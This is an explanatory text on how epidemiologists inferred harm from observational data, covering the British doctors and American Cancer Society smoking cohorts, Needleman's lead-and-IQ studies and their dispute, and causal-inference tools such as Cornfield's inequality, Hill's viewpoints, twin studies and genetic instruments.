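Relative risk can fall while the number of extra deaths rises. *Mortality*, a chapter of the US Surgeon General's 1964 report, found in one large American study that cigarette smokers in their forties died at more than twice the rate of non-smokers of the same age. Among men over 80, the difference was only about 20%. Yet the number of extra deaths per 1,000 smokers rose steadily with age, because old men die at far higher rates to begin with. *Associations between tobacco smoking and mortality* (2025), a study of a large British sample, found roughly the same relative risks in women as in men, although women had lower death rates overall.

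### Hammond and Horn's American volunteers

Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn ran a larger study for the American Cancer Society. They asked the society's volunteers in nine states to each have ten white men between 50 and 69 fill in a questionnaire. The study followed the resulting group of 187,783 men for 44 months.

Men who had never smoked had 12.8 lung cancer deaths per 100,000 a year, and men who had smoked only cigarettes had 127.2, about ten times as many. Hammond and Horn also checked the diagnoses, mostly against microscopic evidence. When they counted only well-established cases and excluded adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer that seemed less closely linked to smoking, men who smoked more than two packs a day had 64 times the death rate of men who had never smoked. That ratio is far less reliable than the tenfold difference because it rests on only four deaths among the non-smokers,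 and two more would have lowered it to about 43.

The sample was large but not representative. Volunteers presumably approached men they knew, who were less likely than other men to live alone or be in hospital. The statistician Joseph Berkson objected that neither this study nor the British one, to which a third of Britain's doctors had not replied, had used scientific sampling.

Selective participation always makes it risky to apply a study's death rates to the whole population. Whether it also distorts the comparison between smokers and non-smokers depends on who is missing. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 smokers and 10 of every 1,000 non-smokers will die in the coming year, a ratio of 2. There are three ways the study might miss some of them:

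| People missing from the study | Smokers' deaths per 1,000 | Non-smokers' deaths per 1,000 | Apparent ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Half of the dying in both groups | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Half of the dying smokers only | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Half of the dying non-smokers only | 20 | 5 | 4 |

If a study misses half of the sick people among both smokers and non-smokers, the ratio of the two groups' death rates stays the same, but the study counts only half of the extra deaths among smokers. Smoking can even look harmless if the study misses only sick smokers.

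This kind of bias could not plausibly explain the lung cancer results. To create a tenfold difference where none existed, the volunteers would have had to miss nine in ten of the non-smokers who were going to die of lung cancer, most of whom had no symptoms when the study began. The bias also tends to fade, since people who are already very ill die early in the follow-up.

A poorly chosen comparison group can bias a study even more. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes two studies by the American Tobacco Company that compared its workers, many of them heavy smokers, with the general population and found no extra deaths. Workers usually have lower death rates than the general population, which includes people too ill to work. This "healthy worker" effect could have hidden the harm from smoking. The company also had no record of which workers smoked.

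### Fifty years of deaths

Doll and his colleagues sent the surviving doctors further questionnaires over the following decades, and at least 94% replied each time. Doctors who ignored a questionnaire stayed in the study, because the researchers could still find out when they died. By November 2001 the researchers had lost track of only 248 of the 31,496 men they were still trying to follow.

To compare lifespans, Doll and colleagues calculated the chance of surviving each five-year age band from its annual death rate *R*:

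chance of surviving five years = e^(−5*R*)

A death rate of 2% a year gives a 90% chance of surviving five years, and 4% gives 82%. Multiplying the survival chances for successive age bands gives the share of men still alive at each age. Among men born between 1900 and 1930, this share fell about ten years earlier for those who kept smoking cigarettes than for lifelong non-smokers.

The ten-year loss is an average over all persistent smokers, including those whom smoking did not kill. About half died because they smoked, and those men lost more than ten years on average. The estimate of a half comes from comparing death rates. If smokers die at *r* times the rate of non-smokers and smoking causes the whole difference, it causes (*r* − 1) ÷ *r* of their deaths. The ratio *r* was about 2 for men born in 1900–09, which gives a half, and about 3 for men born in the 1920s, which gives two-thirds.

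Smoking probably did not cause the whole difference. For instance, smokers also drank more and had more fatal accidents, but accidents, injuries and poisoning made up less than 3% of the excess deaths. Drinking can lower the risk of heart disease, so it may have hidden some of the harm from smoking as well as exaggerating it.

Many of the doctors gave up smoking, which made it possible to measure the benefit:

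| Age at stopping | Years of life gained, compared with continuing |
|---:|---:|
| 60 | 3 |
| 50 | 6 |
| 40 | 9 |
| 30 | 10 |

Some men stopped smoking because they were already ill, so those who stopped between 55 and 64 at first had a slightly higher death rate than those who continued. Doll and colleagues reduced this distortion by comparing death rates only in later age bands, but some of it may remain, so the benefit of stopping late could be larger than the table suggests. *Mortality in relation to smoking: 20 years' observations on male British doctors* (1976), an earlier report on the same doctors, reports another sign that stopping helped. As the doctors smoked less, lung cancer became relatively less common among them, but other cancers did not.

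### What a cohort study cannot do quickly or cheaply

The doctors study greatly underestimated the harm in its first decades. At the death rates of the 1950s, a 70-year-old smoker had a 10% chance of living to 90, compared with 12% for a non-smoker. At the death rates of the 1990s, the figures were 7% and 33%. The old men of the 1950s had grown up before cigarettes were common, so few had smoked them heavily all their lives. A cohort study can measure only the effects of the exposure its members have had. A study of adults who took up AI a few years ago could similarly understate the effects of relying on it from childhood.

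Cohort studies also need very many people when a disease is rare. Doll and Hill's interviewers had found 709 lung cancer patients in about eighteen months, whereas their study of more than 40,000 doctors recorded only 84 lung cancer deaths among the older men in four and a half years. If a disease killed 1 in 100,000 unexposed people a year and exposure doubled the risk, a study could follow 20,000 exposed and 20,000 unexposed people for ten years, and the expected result would be only four deaths among the exposed and two among the unexposed. Chance could easily produce or conceal a difference that small.

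Researchers also have to decide at the start what to record. The first questionnaire covered little beyond the doctors' smoking, and the researchers did not ask about drinking, weight or blood pressure until 1978, when many of the men had already died.

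## Finding harm below the level of symptoms: lead in children

Doll and Hill could count deaths, but researchers who suspected that ordinary amounts of lead were harming children had no comparable event to count, because most exposed children never became ill. They were looking for subclinical harm, which is damage too slight to cause symptoms in an individual but measurable across a population.

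### A threshold based on symptoms

Robert Kehoe put the threshold for lead poisoning at 0.8 parts per million in the blood, roughly 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre), and regarded lower levels as harmless. The lead industry's trade body later defended the same figure, according to *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA*. The trade body argued that lead was natural, that the body excreted it efficiently, and that lead poisoning was a disease of poverty.

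Doctors could not refute this by examining patients. They recognised lead poisoning from signs such as colic, anaemia and brain damage, so measuring their patients' blood could only show the level at which those signs appeared. A child who felt well but learned a little more slowly because of lead would not have stood out, since nobody knew how the same child would have done without it. Even poisoning that caused symptoms was easy to miss. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* quotes Yandell Henderson's 1925 warning that 999 ordinary physicians out of 1,000 would probably fail to recognise it in someone who had inhaled the lead.

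Early evidence gave reason to doubt the threshold. Rice (1990), in *The Health Effects of Environmental Lead Exposure*, describes a 1943 report by Byers and Lord on children treated for lead poisoning. The children later did badly at school and were restless and impulsive. Because they had all been poisoned, their cases did not directly contradict Kehoe, but they showed that the damage could outlast the illness. The margin of safety was also narrow. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, severe brain damage can occur at only two or three times the blood lead level that causes no obvious symptoms.

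### Lead in baby teeth

To look for milder damage, researchers needed to know how much lead each child had absorbed over several years. Lead in blood mainly reflects recent exposure. Bone stores lead for much longer, but researchers could not take bone from healthy children. Children do shed their first teeth, and dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, retains lead from earlier years. Herbert Needleman, an American paediatrician and psychiatrist, reported in 1972 that children in inner-city Philadelphia had more lead in their dentine than children in the suburbs. Dentine lead is a proxy for total past exposure, though it gives little indication of when that exposure occurred.

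*Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (Needleman, Gunnoe and colleagues, 1979) compared children with high and low levels of lead in their teeth, none of whom had a history of lead poisoning. According to a University of Pittsburgh lecture on the study, the team collected teeth from over 2,000 first- and second-grade pupils in two towns near Boston and selected children from the highest and lowest tenths for lead. They tested 58 children with high levels and 100 with low levels. The high-lead group's average IQ was about four and a half points lower, and the group did worse on tests of attention and speech processing. The team examined 39 other variables, and none explained the differences.

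Comparing the extremes makes an effect easier to see, but the groups were small. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, which means that about two-thirds of people score within 15 points of the average. The difference between the two groups' averages was therefore uncertain by about:

15 × √(1/58 + 1/100) ≈ 2.5 points

A difference normally has to be about twice its uncertainty to count as statistically significant, so the study was close to its detection limit. Decisions about which children to include, or which other factors to adjust for, could determine whether the result was significant.

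The comparison also left out children with mid-range lead levels. Teachers' ratings partly filled this gap, because they covered all 2,146 children whose teeth the team had analysed. Needleman and colleagues found that problem behaviour in class became more frequent as tooth lead rose. Teachers can't see a child's lead level, but they often know which children are poor, so their ratings may partly have reflected social background. Rice describes a later follow-up in which children with high tooth lead were five times as likely to have repeated a school year.

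### The dispute over the 1979 study

Two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, accused Needleman of selecting children in a biased way. Education Week (1992) reported Ernhart's complaint that he had left out about 100 children. Excluding children after seeing their scores can create a false difference. Needleman (1992), in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health*, replied that a computer had excluded children with a head injury, a history of lead poisoning or a first language other than English. He produced the line of code, which appeared 24 times in his printouts. The code is good evidence that the same rule applied to every child, but it does not show when he chose the rule.

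Ernhart and Scarr also objected that Needleman had not adjusted properly for confounders, particularly age. Needleman pointed out that the IQ test already corrects for age, but Ernhart thought the correction insufficient. Newsweek's *lead lies and data tape* reported that both critics, and a panel at Needleman's university, believed lead would have shown no effect on IQ in a model that included age.

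Their third criticism was that he had run too many tests. A researcher who makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. But advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) noted significant results for overall IQ, verbal IQ and 9 of the 11 classroom ratings. Chance alone would make about one in 20 ratings significant. The ratings overlap, so they are not 9 independent findings, but chance is still unlikely to explain so many.

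At the advisers' request, Needleman's team reanalysed the data twice in the mid-1980s to test these objections, and an EPA office did a third reanalysis. All three confirmed the link between lead and IQ. Joel Schwartz, an EPA scientist, later added age and other variables to the analysis and restored the 100 excluded children. He told Education Week that the conclusions remained valid.

The accusation of misconduct took longer to resolve. Ernhart and Scarr had examined Needleman's printouts as witnesses for the defence in a lawsuit over lead pollution in Utah, and their complaint reached the National Institutes of Health, which had funded some of his work. Ernhart had received about $60,000 a year in research money from a lead industry group for about six years. Needleman campaigned for stricter limits on lead and had refused to give the industry his data. *On Being a Whistleblower* (Ernhart,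 Scarr and Geneson, 1993), which the two critics wrote with their lawyer, defended the complaint as a scientist's duty.

In 1991, a University of Pittsburgh panel found no fraud or plagiarism by Needleman but could not rule out misrepresentation. In May 1992, after two days of public hearings, a second panel unanimously found no evidence of misconduct. The federal Office of Research Integrity also cleared him of misconduct in 1994 (Sklaroff 1994, *Health Column*). But the office found that he had misrepresented details of his methods and published incorrectly plotted graphs, and it told him to correct them.

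Those errors were real, but the main result held up in the reanalyses. Reanalyzing the same data can't show whether the result holds for other children, so the case for subclinical harm depended on further studies.

### Following children from birth

Several later studies examined children with lower lead levels than those in Needleman's study. In Edinburgh, test scores fell steadily as blood lead rose from about 5 to 25 micrograms per decilitre, with no sign of a threshold. Other studies found no effect. *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence* describes a 1994 review in which Stuart Pocock and colleagues examined 26 studies and concluded that low-level lead might cause a small loss of IQ, but that other explanations remained possible.

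Most of the early studies measured lead and ability at about the same age, so they could easily have missed the period of exposure that mattered. Birth cohort studies avoid this problem by measuring lead in the umbilical cord, then testing the child's blood and abilities repeatedly. In a Boston cohort, babies with high cord lead (14.6 micrograms per decilitre on average) scored 4 to 7 points lower on a test of mental development than babies with low cord lead (1.8 micrograms). When the children were nearly five, their scores were related to the lead in their blood at age two, but not to the level at the time of the test. Rice points out that a study measuring only the current level would have found no relationship.

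Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children’s Intellectual Function*, combined seven birth cohorts from the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia, with 1,333 children in total. They adjusted for study site, birth weight, the mother's IQ and education, and how stimulating the home was. Their main model is equivalent to:

change in IQ = −2.70 × ln(new blood lead ÷ old blood lead)

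In this formula, each doubling of blood lead lowers the score by about 1.9 points, whatever the starting level, so the first microgram does more damage than the twentieth. The table gives the estimates as first published, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Rise in blood lead (micrograms per decilitre) | Estimated IQ loss (95% confidence interval) | Loss per microgram |
|---|---:|---:|
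| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 (2.4–5.3) | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 (1.2–2.6) | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 (0.7–1.5) | 0.11 |

A logarithmic formula always gives a steeper loss at low levels, so the table alone cannot show that the real loss is steeper there. Lanphear and colleagues chose the logarithm because a straight line fitted the data poorly and a flexible curve fitted to the data had a shape similar to the logarithm's. They also fitted separate straight lines for children with low and high lead. Among the 103 children whose blood lead had never reached 7.5 micrograms, each additional microgram was associated with a loss of 2.9 points, compared with 0.2 among the rest, and the difference was statistically significant. When they divided the children at 10 micrograms instead, the loss was again steeper in the low group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

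The evidence that lead lowers IQ is therefore stronger than the evidence for how steep the loss is at low levels. The coefficient of 2.70 stayed between 2.36 and 2.94 when any one cohort was left out. But 69 of the 103 children with the least lead came from one city, Rochester in New York State, and the confidence interval for all 103 ran from 0.7 to 5.2 IQ points lost per microgram.

Ernhart objected that only one of the four measures of blood lead was significantly linked to IQ among children with low lead. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006) replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* that the investigators, who then included Ernhart, had agreed in advance to focus on whichever measure best predicted IQ. This rule limited the number of tests, but the measure it selected might have predicted IQ best partly by luck.

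They used the blood sample taken closest to the IQ test, which gives up some of the advantage of following children from birth. A child who develops slowly may keep putting dusty hands and toys in their mouth longer, and so swallow more lead. In that case, slow development would have caused some of the high lead readings, rather than the reverse.

### Lead or poverty?

Poor families are more likely to live in old houses with flaking lead paint or beside busy roads, and poverty can lower test scores in many other ways. In the pooled data, children whose mothers had left school before the twelfth grade had a median blood lead of 12.0 micrograms and an average IQ of 90, compared with 5.5 micrograms and 106 for children whose mothers had studied beyond the twelfth grade. The formula attributes only about 2 points of that IQ gap to lead.

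Adjusting for birth weight and for differences between the children's mothers and homes reduced the estimated effect of lead by about two-fifths, from a coefficient of 4.66 to 2.70. The estimate might have fallen further if the researchers had measured those factors more accurately or included others, such as the mother's depression.

Adjustment can also remove some of the real effect. If lead causes babies to be born early or small, and this harms their development, comparing only babies of similar weight leaves out that harm. In a Cincinnati cohort, the estimated loss on an infant development test was 5.7 points for each logarithmic unit of blood lead, but 8.0 points when counting lead's effects through birth weight and length of pregnancy. A mother's childhood exposure might also have lowered her IQ, so adjusting for her IQ could hide some of the harm that lead did to the family.

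Lanphear and colleagues acknowledged that observing children could not settle whether lead caused the harm, and relied partly on experiments in which lead impaired learning in rodents and monkeys. Family income cannot explain those results, but animal experiments can't be used to estimate how many IQ points a child loses.

### Lead in petrol and in blood

A national health survey that tested Americans' blood between February 1976 and February 1980 helped show where most children's lead came from, which the IQ studies had not established. The survey tested 9,933 samples, according to LEAD Action News, an Australian campaign newsletter. *National Estimates of Blood Lead Levels* (Mahaffey, Annest and colleagues, 1982) found that only 22% of people had less than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level that US health officials adopted in 1991 as the limit for children. Before 1970,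 the limit had been 60 micrograms.

Average blood lead fell 37% during the survey, from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms, according to a preliminary report from CDC, the US disease control agency. It fell in both sexes and in every age and racial group. The analysts found that neither drift in the laboratory's measurements nor changes over time in the regions, income groups and seasons surveyed explained the fall.

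The most obvious change in the environment was in petrol. American manufacturers began fitting catalytic converters to new cars in 1975 to reduce other exhaust gases, and those cars needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins the converters. Joseph Annest and colleagues published the full analysis in 1983. According to Cry Wolf Project (1983), an advocacy site that summarises their paper, lead in petrol fell by 50% over the same period.

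The shared timing was weak evidence by itself, but lead was known to pass from exhaust into blood, and Annest and colleagues thought changes in paint or diet were unlikely to explain the fall in blood lead. How much petrol contributed is less certain. If nothing else had changed, a 37% fall in blood lead from halving the lead in petrol would mean that petrol had supplied about three-quarters of the lead in blood. An isotope study in the Italian city of Turin suggested a much smaller share. Petrol there had contained lead from the Broken Hill mine in Australia, which has a distinctive isotope ratio. When the supply changed in 1979, the Broken Hill signature in people's blood fell by about 30%. The estimates may differ because Americans absorbed more lead from traffic than Italians did, or because lead from other sources, such as food cans sealed with lead, also declined during the survey.

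Later surveys recorded a much larger fall. Quest Diagnostics' *Childhood blood lead levels have declined by 95% over the past 45* reports that the average for American children aged one to five dropped from 15.2 micrograms in 1976–80 to 0.83 in 2011–16. The surveys did not measure intelligence, but by the pooled formula, a fall from 15.2 to 2.4 micrograms, the lowest level in the table above, would correspond to a gain of roughly 5 IQ points.

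### What five points do to a population

Five points sounds trivial for one child, but a small shift in the average greatly changes the number of people at the extremes. If IQ follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 15, the share of people below 70 is:

share below 70 = Φ((70 − mean) ÷ 15)

Φ is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. With a mean of 100, a score of 70 is 2 standard deviations below it, and the share is 2.3%. With a mean of 95 it is only 1.67 below, and the share is 4.8%. The same calculation at the upper end gives these numbers for a million children:

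| | Mean IQ 100 | Mean IQ 95 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below 70 | 22,800 | 47,800 |
| Above 130 | 22,800 | 9,800 |

If every child lost five IQ points, the number below 70, a common cut-off for intellectual disability, would more than double, and the number above 130 would fall by more than half. If instead half the children lost ten points and the rest lost none, the mean would still be 95, but 5.7% would be below 70 and 1.3% above 130.

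No parent or doctor could recognise the loss in a particular child. A child who would have scored 105 scores 100 instead, which is average, and the same child's score can easily vary by a few points from day to day.

National average scores could also hide the loss. Publishers periodically reset IQ tests so that a new sample averages 100. If every child in a country lost five points, the next version of the test would still have an average of 100. A test of people's unaided judgement would have the same fault if its publisher reset the average after most people had come to rely on AI. The lead studies avoided this problem by comparing children with more lead to children with less, using the same test within each place.

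## Inferring cause without experiments

The lead studies compared children who had already absorbed different amounts of the metal, and the smoking studies compared people who had chosen whether to smoke. An experiment would have given clearer evidence, but researchers may not give children lead. The British statistician Ronald Fisher had developed the theory of randomised experiments. His *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958) imagined a proper test of smoking, which would forbid a thousand teenagers ever to smoke and make another thousand, chosen at random, smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day. With CFCs and carbon dioxide, scientists can't pollute one atmosphere and keep another clean for comparison, because there is only one.

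### What would otherwise have happened

Smoking caused a man's lung cancer if, had he never smoked, he would have developed it later or not at all. Epidemiologists call this definition counterfactual because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Austin Bradford Hill gave a practical version in his 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease*, where he said the decisive question was whether changing the exposure would change how often the disease occurs.

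Nobody can watch the same man both smoke and not smoke, so researchers compare groups. The difference they observe has two parts:

observed difference in risk = effect of smoking on the smokers + difference that would exist if nobody smoked

Random assignment makes the pre-existing difference zero, apart from chance, because a coin toss is unrelated to anyone's genes, income or health. When people choose for themselves, it could be large. Fisher argued that it might account for the whole association between smoking and lung cancer.

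For the atmosphere, scientists usually estimate the missing comparison with a model, as they did when they simulated how Antarctic ozone would vary naturally.

### Fisher's genetic explanation

Fisher accepted that smokers had more lung cancer, but he saw three possible reasons. Smoking might cause cancer, early cancer might lead people to smoke, or something else might cause both. He did not rule out that early cancer led to smoking, since people often reach for a cigarette when irritated, and a slightly inflamed lung might make them do so for years before a diagnosis. But he thought a common cause, most obviously genes, was more likely. Inbred strains of mice differ in how often they develop cancer. If some people inherited both a taste for cigarettes and a tendency to lung cancer, smokers would have more of the disease even if cigarettes were harmless.

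He supported this with data on twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so a trait that genes influence should be more alike in identical pairs. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, Fisher (1958) reported that smoking habits differed distinctly in 12 of 51 identical pairs of German men (24%), compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs (52%). A critic suggested that identical twins might copy each other. In *Cancer and Smoking*, Fisher (1958) answered with British data, mostly on women. Smoking habits were similar in 23 of 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth, and in 21 of 26 identical pairs who had grown up together.

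Fisher also gave more weight to the puzzling finding that lung cancer patients were less likely than other patients to say they inhaled. Heavy smokers inhaled more often than light smokers and had more lung cancer, so even if inhaling had no effect on cancer risk, the cancer patients should have been more likely to inhale.

The twin data were good evidence that genes influence smoking, but they did not include who developed lung cancer. For Fisher's explanation to hold, the same genes would have to strongly affect both smoking and lung cancer. The inhaling result was a fair objection, though Doll and Hill suspected that patients had misunderstood the question about inhaling. Hammond's later study of a million Americans found more lung cancer among men who said they inhaled deeply.

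### Cornfield's inequality

In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors, including Hammond and Wynder, replied to the critics. The hidden factor was the hardest argument for them to answer, according to *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009). They could not measure a factor that nobody had identified, but they calculated that, to explain a relative risk of 9 by itself, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

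The proof for a yes-or-no factor is short. Suppose smoking has no effect on lung cancer. A share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers have the factor. People with it have a risk *a* of lung cancer, and people without it have a lower risk *b*, whether or not they smoke. The average risk in each group depends only on how many people have the factor:

relative risk = [*a* × *p*₁ + *b* × (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*a* × *p*₀ + *b* × (1 − *p*₀)]

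The claim is that this cannot exceed *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀. Multiplying out and cancelling the terms that contain *a* turns the claim into:

*b* × *p*₀ × (1 − *p*₁) ≤ *b* × *p*₁ × (1 − *p*₀)

This is true whenever *p*₁ is at least *p*₀. The relative risk equals *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀ only if *b* is zero, meaning that nobody without the factor gets lung cancer. Any lung cancer among people without the factor brings the relative risk between smokers and non-smokers closer to 1.

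If 10% of non-smokers had the factor, at least 90% of smokers would need to have it. If more than one non-smoker in nine had it, it could not explain the association alone, because more than 100% of smokers would need to have it. Cornfield and his co-authors also cited a relative risk of about 60 for heavy smokers, although that figure rested on few deaths among non-smokers. A factor that explained this higher risk alone would have to be present in fewer than 2% of non-smokers.

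The factor must also raise the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold, because the smokers' average risk can't be higher than *a* and the non-smokers' can't be lower than *b*. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, points out that Cornfield proved only the requirement about how common the factor is, although people often credit him with proving both.

The proof assumes that the relative risk of 9 was not distorted by chance or by how researchers chose and questioned people. It also assumes a single factor. Several weaker factors could together explain the association, but some combination of them would still have to be nine times as common among smokers. The inequality rules out weak factors only as the whole explanation. A factor that was twice as common among smokers and tripled the risk could have made a true relative risk of 6 look like 9.

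The inequality could not rule out such a factor. Cornfield and his co-authors argued that nobody had suggested a plausible candidate and that finding one was very unlikely.

A modern extension, the E-value, combines the two requirements. If the hidden factor's links with the exposure and with the disease are equally strong, each must be at least:

E-value = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

*RR* is the observed relative risk. For a relative risk of 9, the E-value is about 17.5. For the relative risk of 1.25 that studies of passive smoking typically found, it is only 1.8, so a much weaker hidden factor could explain the association.

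The rapid rise in lung cancer also counted against Fisher's genetic hypothesis, since a population's genes barely change in a few decades. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* gives this as the main reason the hypothesis was rejected in the 1950s. Fisher thought better diagnosis and the growth of towns could explain the rise. He also noted that lung cancer was increasing faster in men although smoking had spread more among women, but lung cancer takes decades to develop, so deaths in the 1950s largely reflected earlier smoking, when far more men than women smoked. The trend alone could not exclude a gene that made smokers more vulnerable to some new pollutant, but that explanation would still have to satisfy Cornfield's inequality.

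### Hill's nine viewpoints

In his 1965 lecture, Hill described nine aspects of an association to consider before deciding that it is causal. The last column below gives one way each can mislead.

| Viewpoint | Question | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the relative risk large? | A real cause may raise the risk only slightly |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | They may share the same error |
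| Specificity | Is the exposure linked mainly to one disease? | One cause can produce many diseases |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Undiagnosed disease may already have changed behaviour |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure mean more disease? | A confounder may increase with the exposure |
| Plausibility | Is there a likely mechanism? | Scientists may not have discovered it yet |
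| Coherence | Does it fit what is known about the disease? | Existing knowledge may be wrong |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the disease? | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| Analogy | Does something similar cause similar harm? | The resemblance may be superficial |

The association between smoking and lung cancer was strong. Hill argued that another feature of life could explain so large a relative risk only if it were so closely tied to smoking that researchers should easily detect it. He admitted that diet or lack of exercise might account for much of the smaller excess of heart disease among smokers.

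The gradient was also clear among the British doctors, but a gradient can be misleading. For example, if heavier smokers also drink more, deaths from liver disease would rise with the number of cigarettes smoked even if smoking did not harm the liver.

Consistency was more open to dispute. By 1964, 29 studies that looked back at patients' habits and 7 that followed people forward had linked smoking to lung cancer. Fisher had already dismissed an earlier count of 19 studies as "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". Hill partly agreed. He described a study that asked patients having surgery for ulcers or hernias about recent family crises. Someone whose wife has just left can postpone a hernia operation but not treatment for a perforated ulcer, so the ulcer patients would report more crises even if crises did not cause ulcers. Repeating the study would reproduce the error. Hill therefore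 gave more weight to agreement between different methods, such as interviewing patients and following healthy people.

Timing helps to answer Fisher's suggestion that early cancer might cause smoking. He imagined a pre-cancerous condition lasting about fifteen years, but most smokers start young and most lung cancer appears after 50. To cause smoking, the condition would have to begin decades earlier than he supposed.

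Hill refused to turn the viewpoints into rules, saying that none could prove or disprove a cause and none was indispensable. His best example was a nickel refinery in South Wales, where 16 workers and pensioners died of lung cancer in 1929–38 when about one such death was expected, and 11 died of nasal cancer when fewer than one was expected. No other study could confirm the result, nobody had identified the chemical responsible, and until recently animal experiments had given no support. Yet men who joined after changes to the refinery in 1923 had no nasal cancers and no excess of lung cancer. On a checklist, the case would have scored poorly for consistency and plausibility, but Hill thought hardly anyone would doubt the hazard.

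Hill wanted his viewpoints to help people decide whether any other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect. But according to *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, teachers often present them as a checklist, without any method for deciding whether an association passes each item or what the final score means.

### Natural experiments, twins and genes

In a natural experiment, an event or arrangement that people did not choose exposes some of them and spares others. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, two companies supplied water to many of the same streets. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company drew its water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames, while the Lambeth Company had moved its intake upstream. John Snow found 71 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall and 5 per 10,000 supplied by Lambeth. The comparison would have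 been misleading if Lambeth's customers had been much richer or had smaller households, but neighbours on the same street were probably fairly similar. An unexpected failure of an AI service could provide a similar comparison, since the people who lost access would not have chosen to.

Comparing identical twins tests Fisher's explanation directly, because inherited genes cannot explain why a smoker is less healthy than an identical twin who doesn't smoke. A study of such pairs found more lung cancer in the smokers, but it wasn't published until 1996. Few identical pairs differ in smoking and fewer still develop lung cancer, so researchers also look for other biological effects. *Effects of smoking on genome-wide DNA methylation profiles* compared methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that can affect how genes work, in 53 identical pairs in which one twin smoked and the other had never smoked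 regularly. At one site, the smoker had less methylation in 51 of the 53 pairs. Although a change in methylation is not cancer, this is strong evidence of a biological difference that inherited genes did not cause.

Twins who differ in smoking may also differ in other ways. *Smoking remains associated with education after controlling for social background* pooled 18 groups of twins and found that men who smoked had 0.55 fewer years of education than their fraternal twins who had never smoked, but only 0.19 fewer when the twins were identical. Shared genes therefore explain part of the link between smoking and education. The remaining gap means confounding is possible even within identical pairs.

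Genetic variants can also serve as instruments, which are factors that change people's exposure without otherwise affecting the disease. Parents pass on variants more or less at random, so a variant that makes people smoke more creates something like a trial. Researchers can then estimate the effect of the exposure:

effect of exposure on disease = effect of variant on disease ÷ effect of variant on exposure

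Using a genetic variant to test whether an exposure causes a disease is valid only if the variant affects the exposure, is unrelated to confounders, and affects the disease only through the exposure. For example, each copy of a common variant in a nicotine receptor gene leads smokers to smoke about one more cigarette a day and raises their risk of lung cancer by about 30%. Later studies found little or no effect on lung cancer risk in people who had never smoked. This supports smoking as the cause, because a variant that caused cancer by itself should also have raised the risk in non-smokers.

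However, the size of the effect shows how the method can go wrong. In the British doctors study, lung cancer deaths rose roughly in line with the number of cigarettes, so going from 20 to 21 a day should raise the risk by about 5%, not 30%. Either carriers take in more smoke from each cigarette or the variant also acts in another way. Measurements of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, suggest that carriers absorb more than their cigarette counts would predict. *Causation, mediation and explanation* points out that, in general, measuring an intermediate step poorly makes its contribution look too small.

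Fisher was therefore right that the same gene can affect both smoking and lung cancer. But this variant is far less than nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, so it cannot explain the association.

### Combining methods with different errors

Triangulation combines several methods whose likely errors are largely unrelated. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, require the methods to address the same causal question and to account for when people were exposed and for how long. Researchers should also state the likely direction of each method's error. If one method probably overstates an effect and another probably understates it, agreement between them is especially convincing.

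The studies linking smoking to lung cancer were vulnerable to different errors. Faulty memory could distort interviews with cancer patients but could not distort a cohort study in the same way. Social background could confound a cohort study but is much less likely to confound a comparison of identical twins. Ancestry could confound a genetic study if both the variant and lung cancer were more common in one ethnic group. If smoking were harmless, these unrelated errors would all have to make it look harmful.

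Adjusting the same data in several statistical ways is not triangulation, because every version has the same badly measured or missing confounders. Triangulation can also fail if methods that look different share an error, or if researchers choose methods after seeing which results agree. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends deliberately selecting complementary methods and carrying them out together.

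### When a trial disagreed: hormone therapy

Some critics think researchers and doctors routinely read too much into observational studies. *Deming, data and observational studies* (Young and Karr, 2011) collected 52 claims from such studies that randomised trials had later tested. The trials confirmed none of them, and in five cases found a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. Young and Karr did not choose the claims systematically, and many concerned vitamins, which health-conscious people are more likely to take. A Cochrane review by Anglemyer, Horvath and Bero (2014) compared observational studies with randomised trials across many medical questions and found little difference in their results on average, though observational studies can still be seriously wrong in particular cases.

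Researchers often ignore unmeasured confounding. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) cites a survey in which 52 of 69 papers did not discuss it at all.

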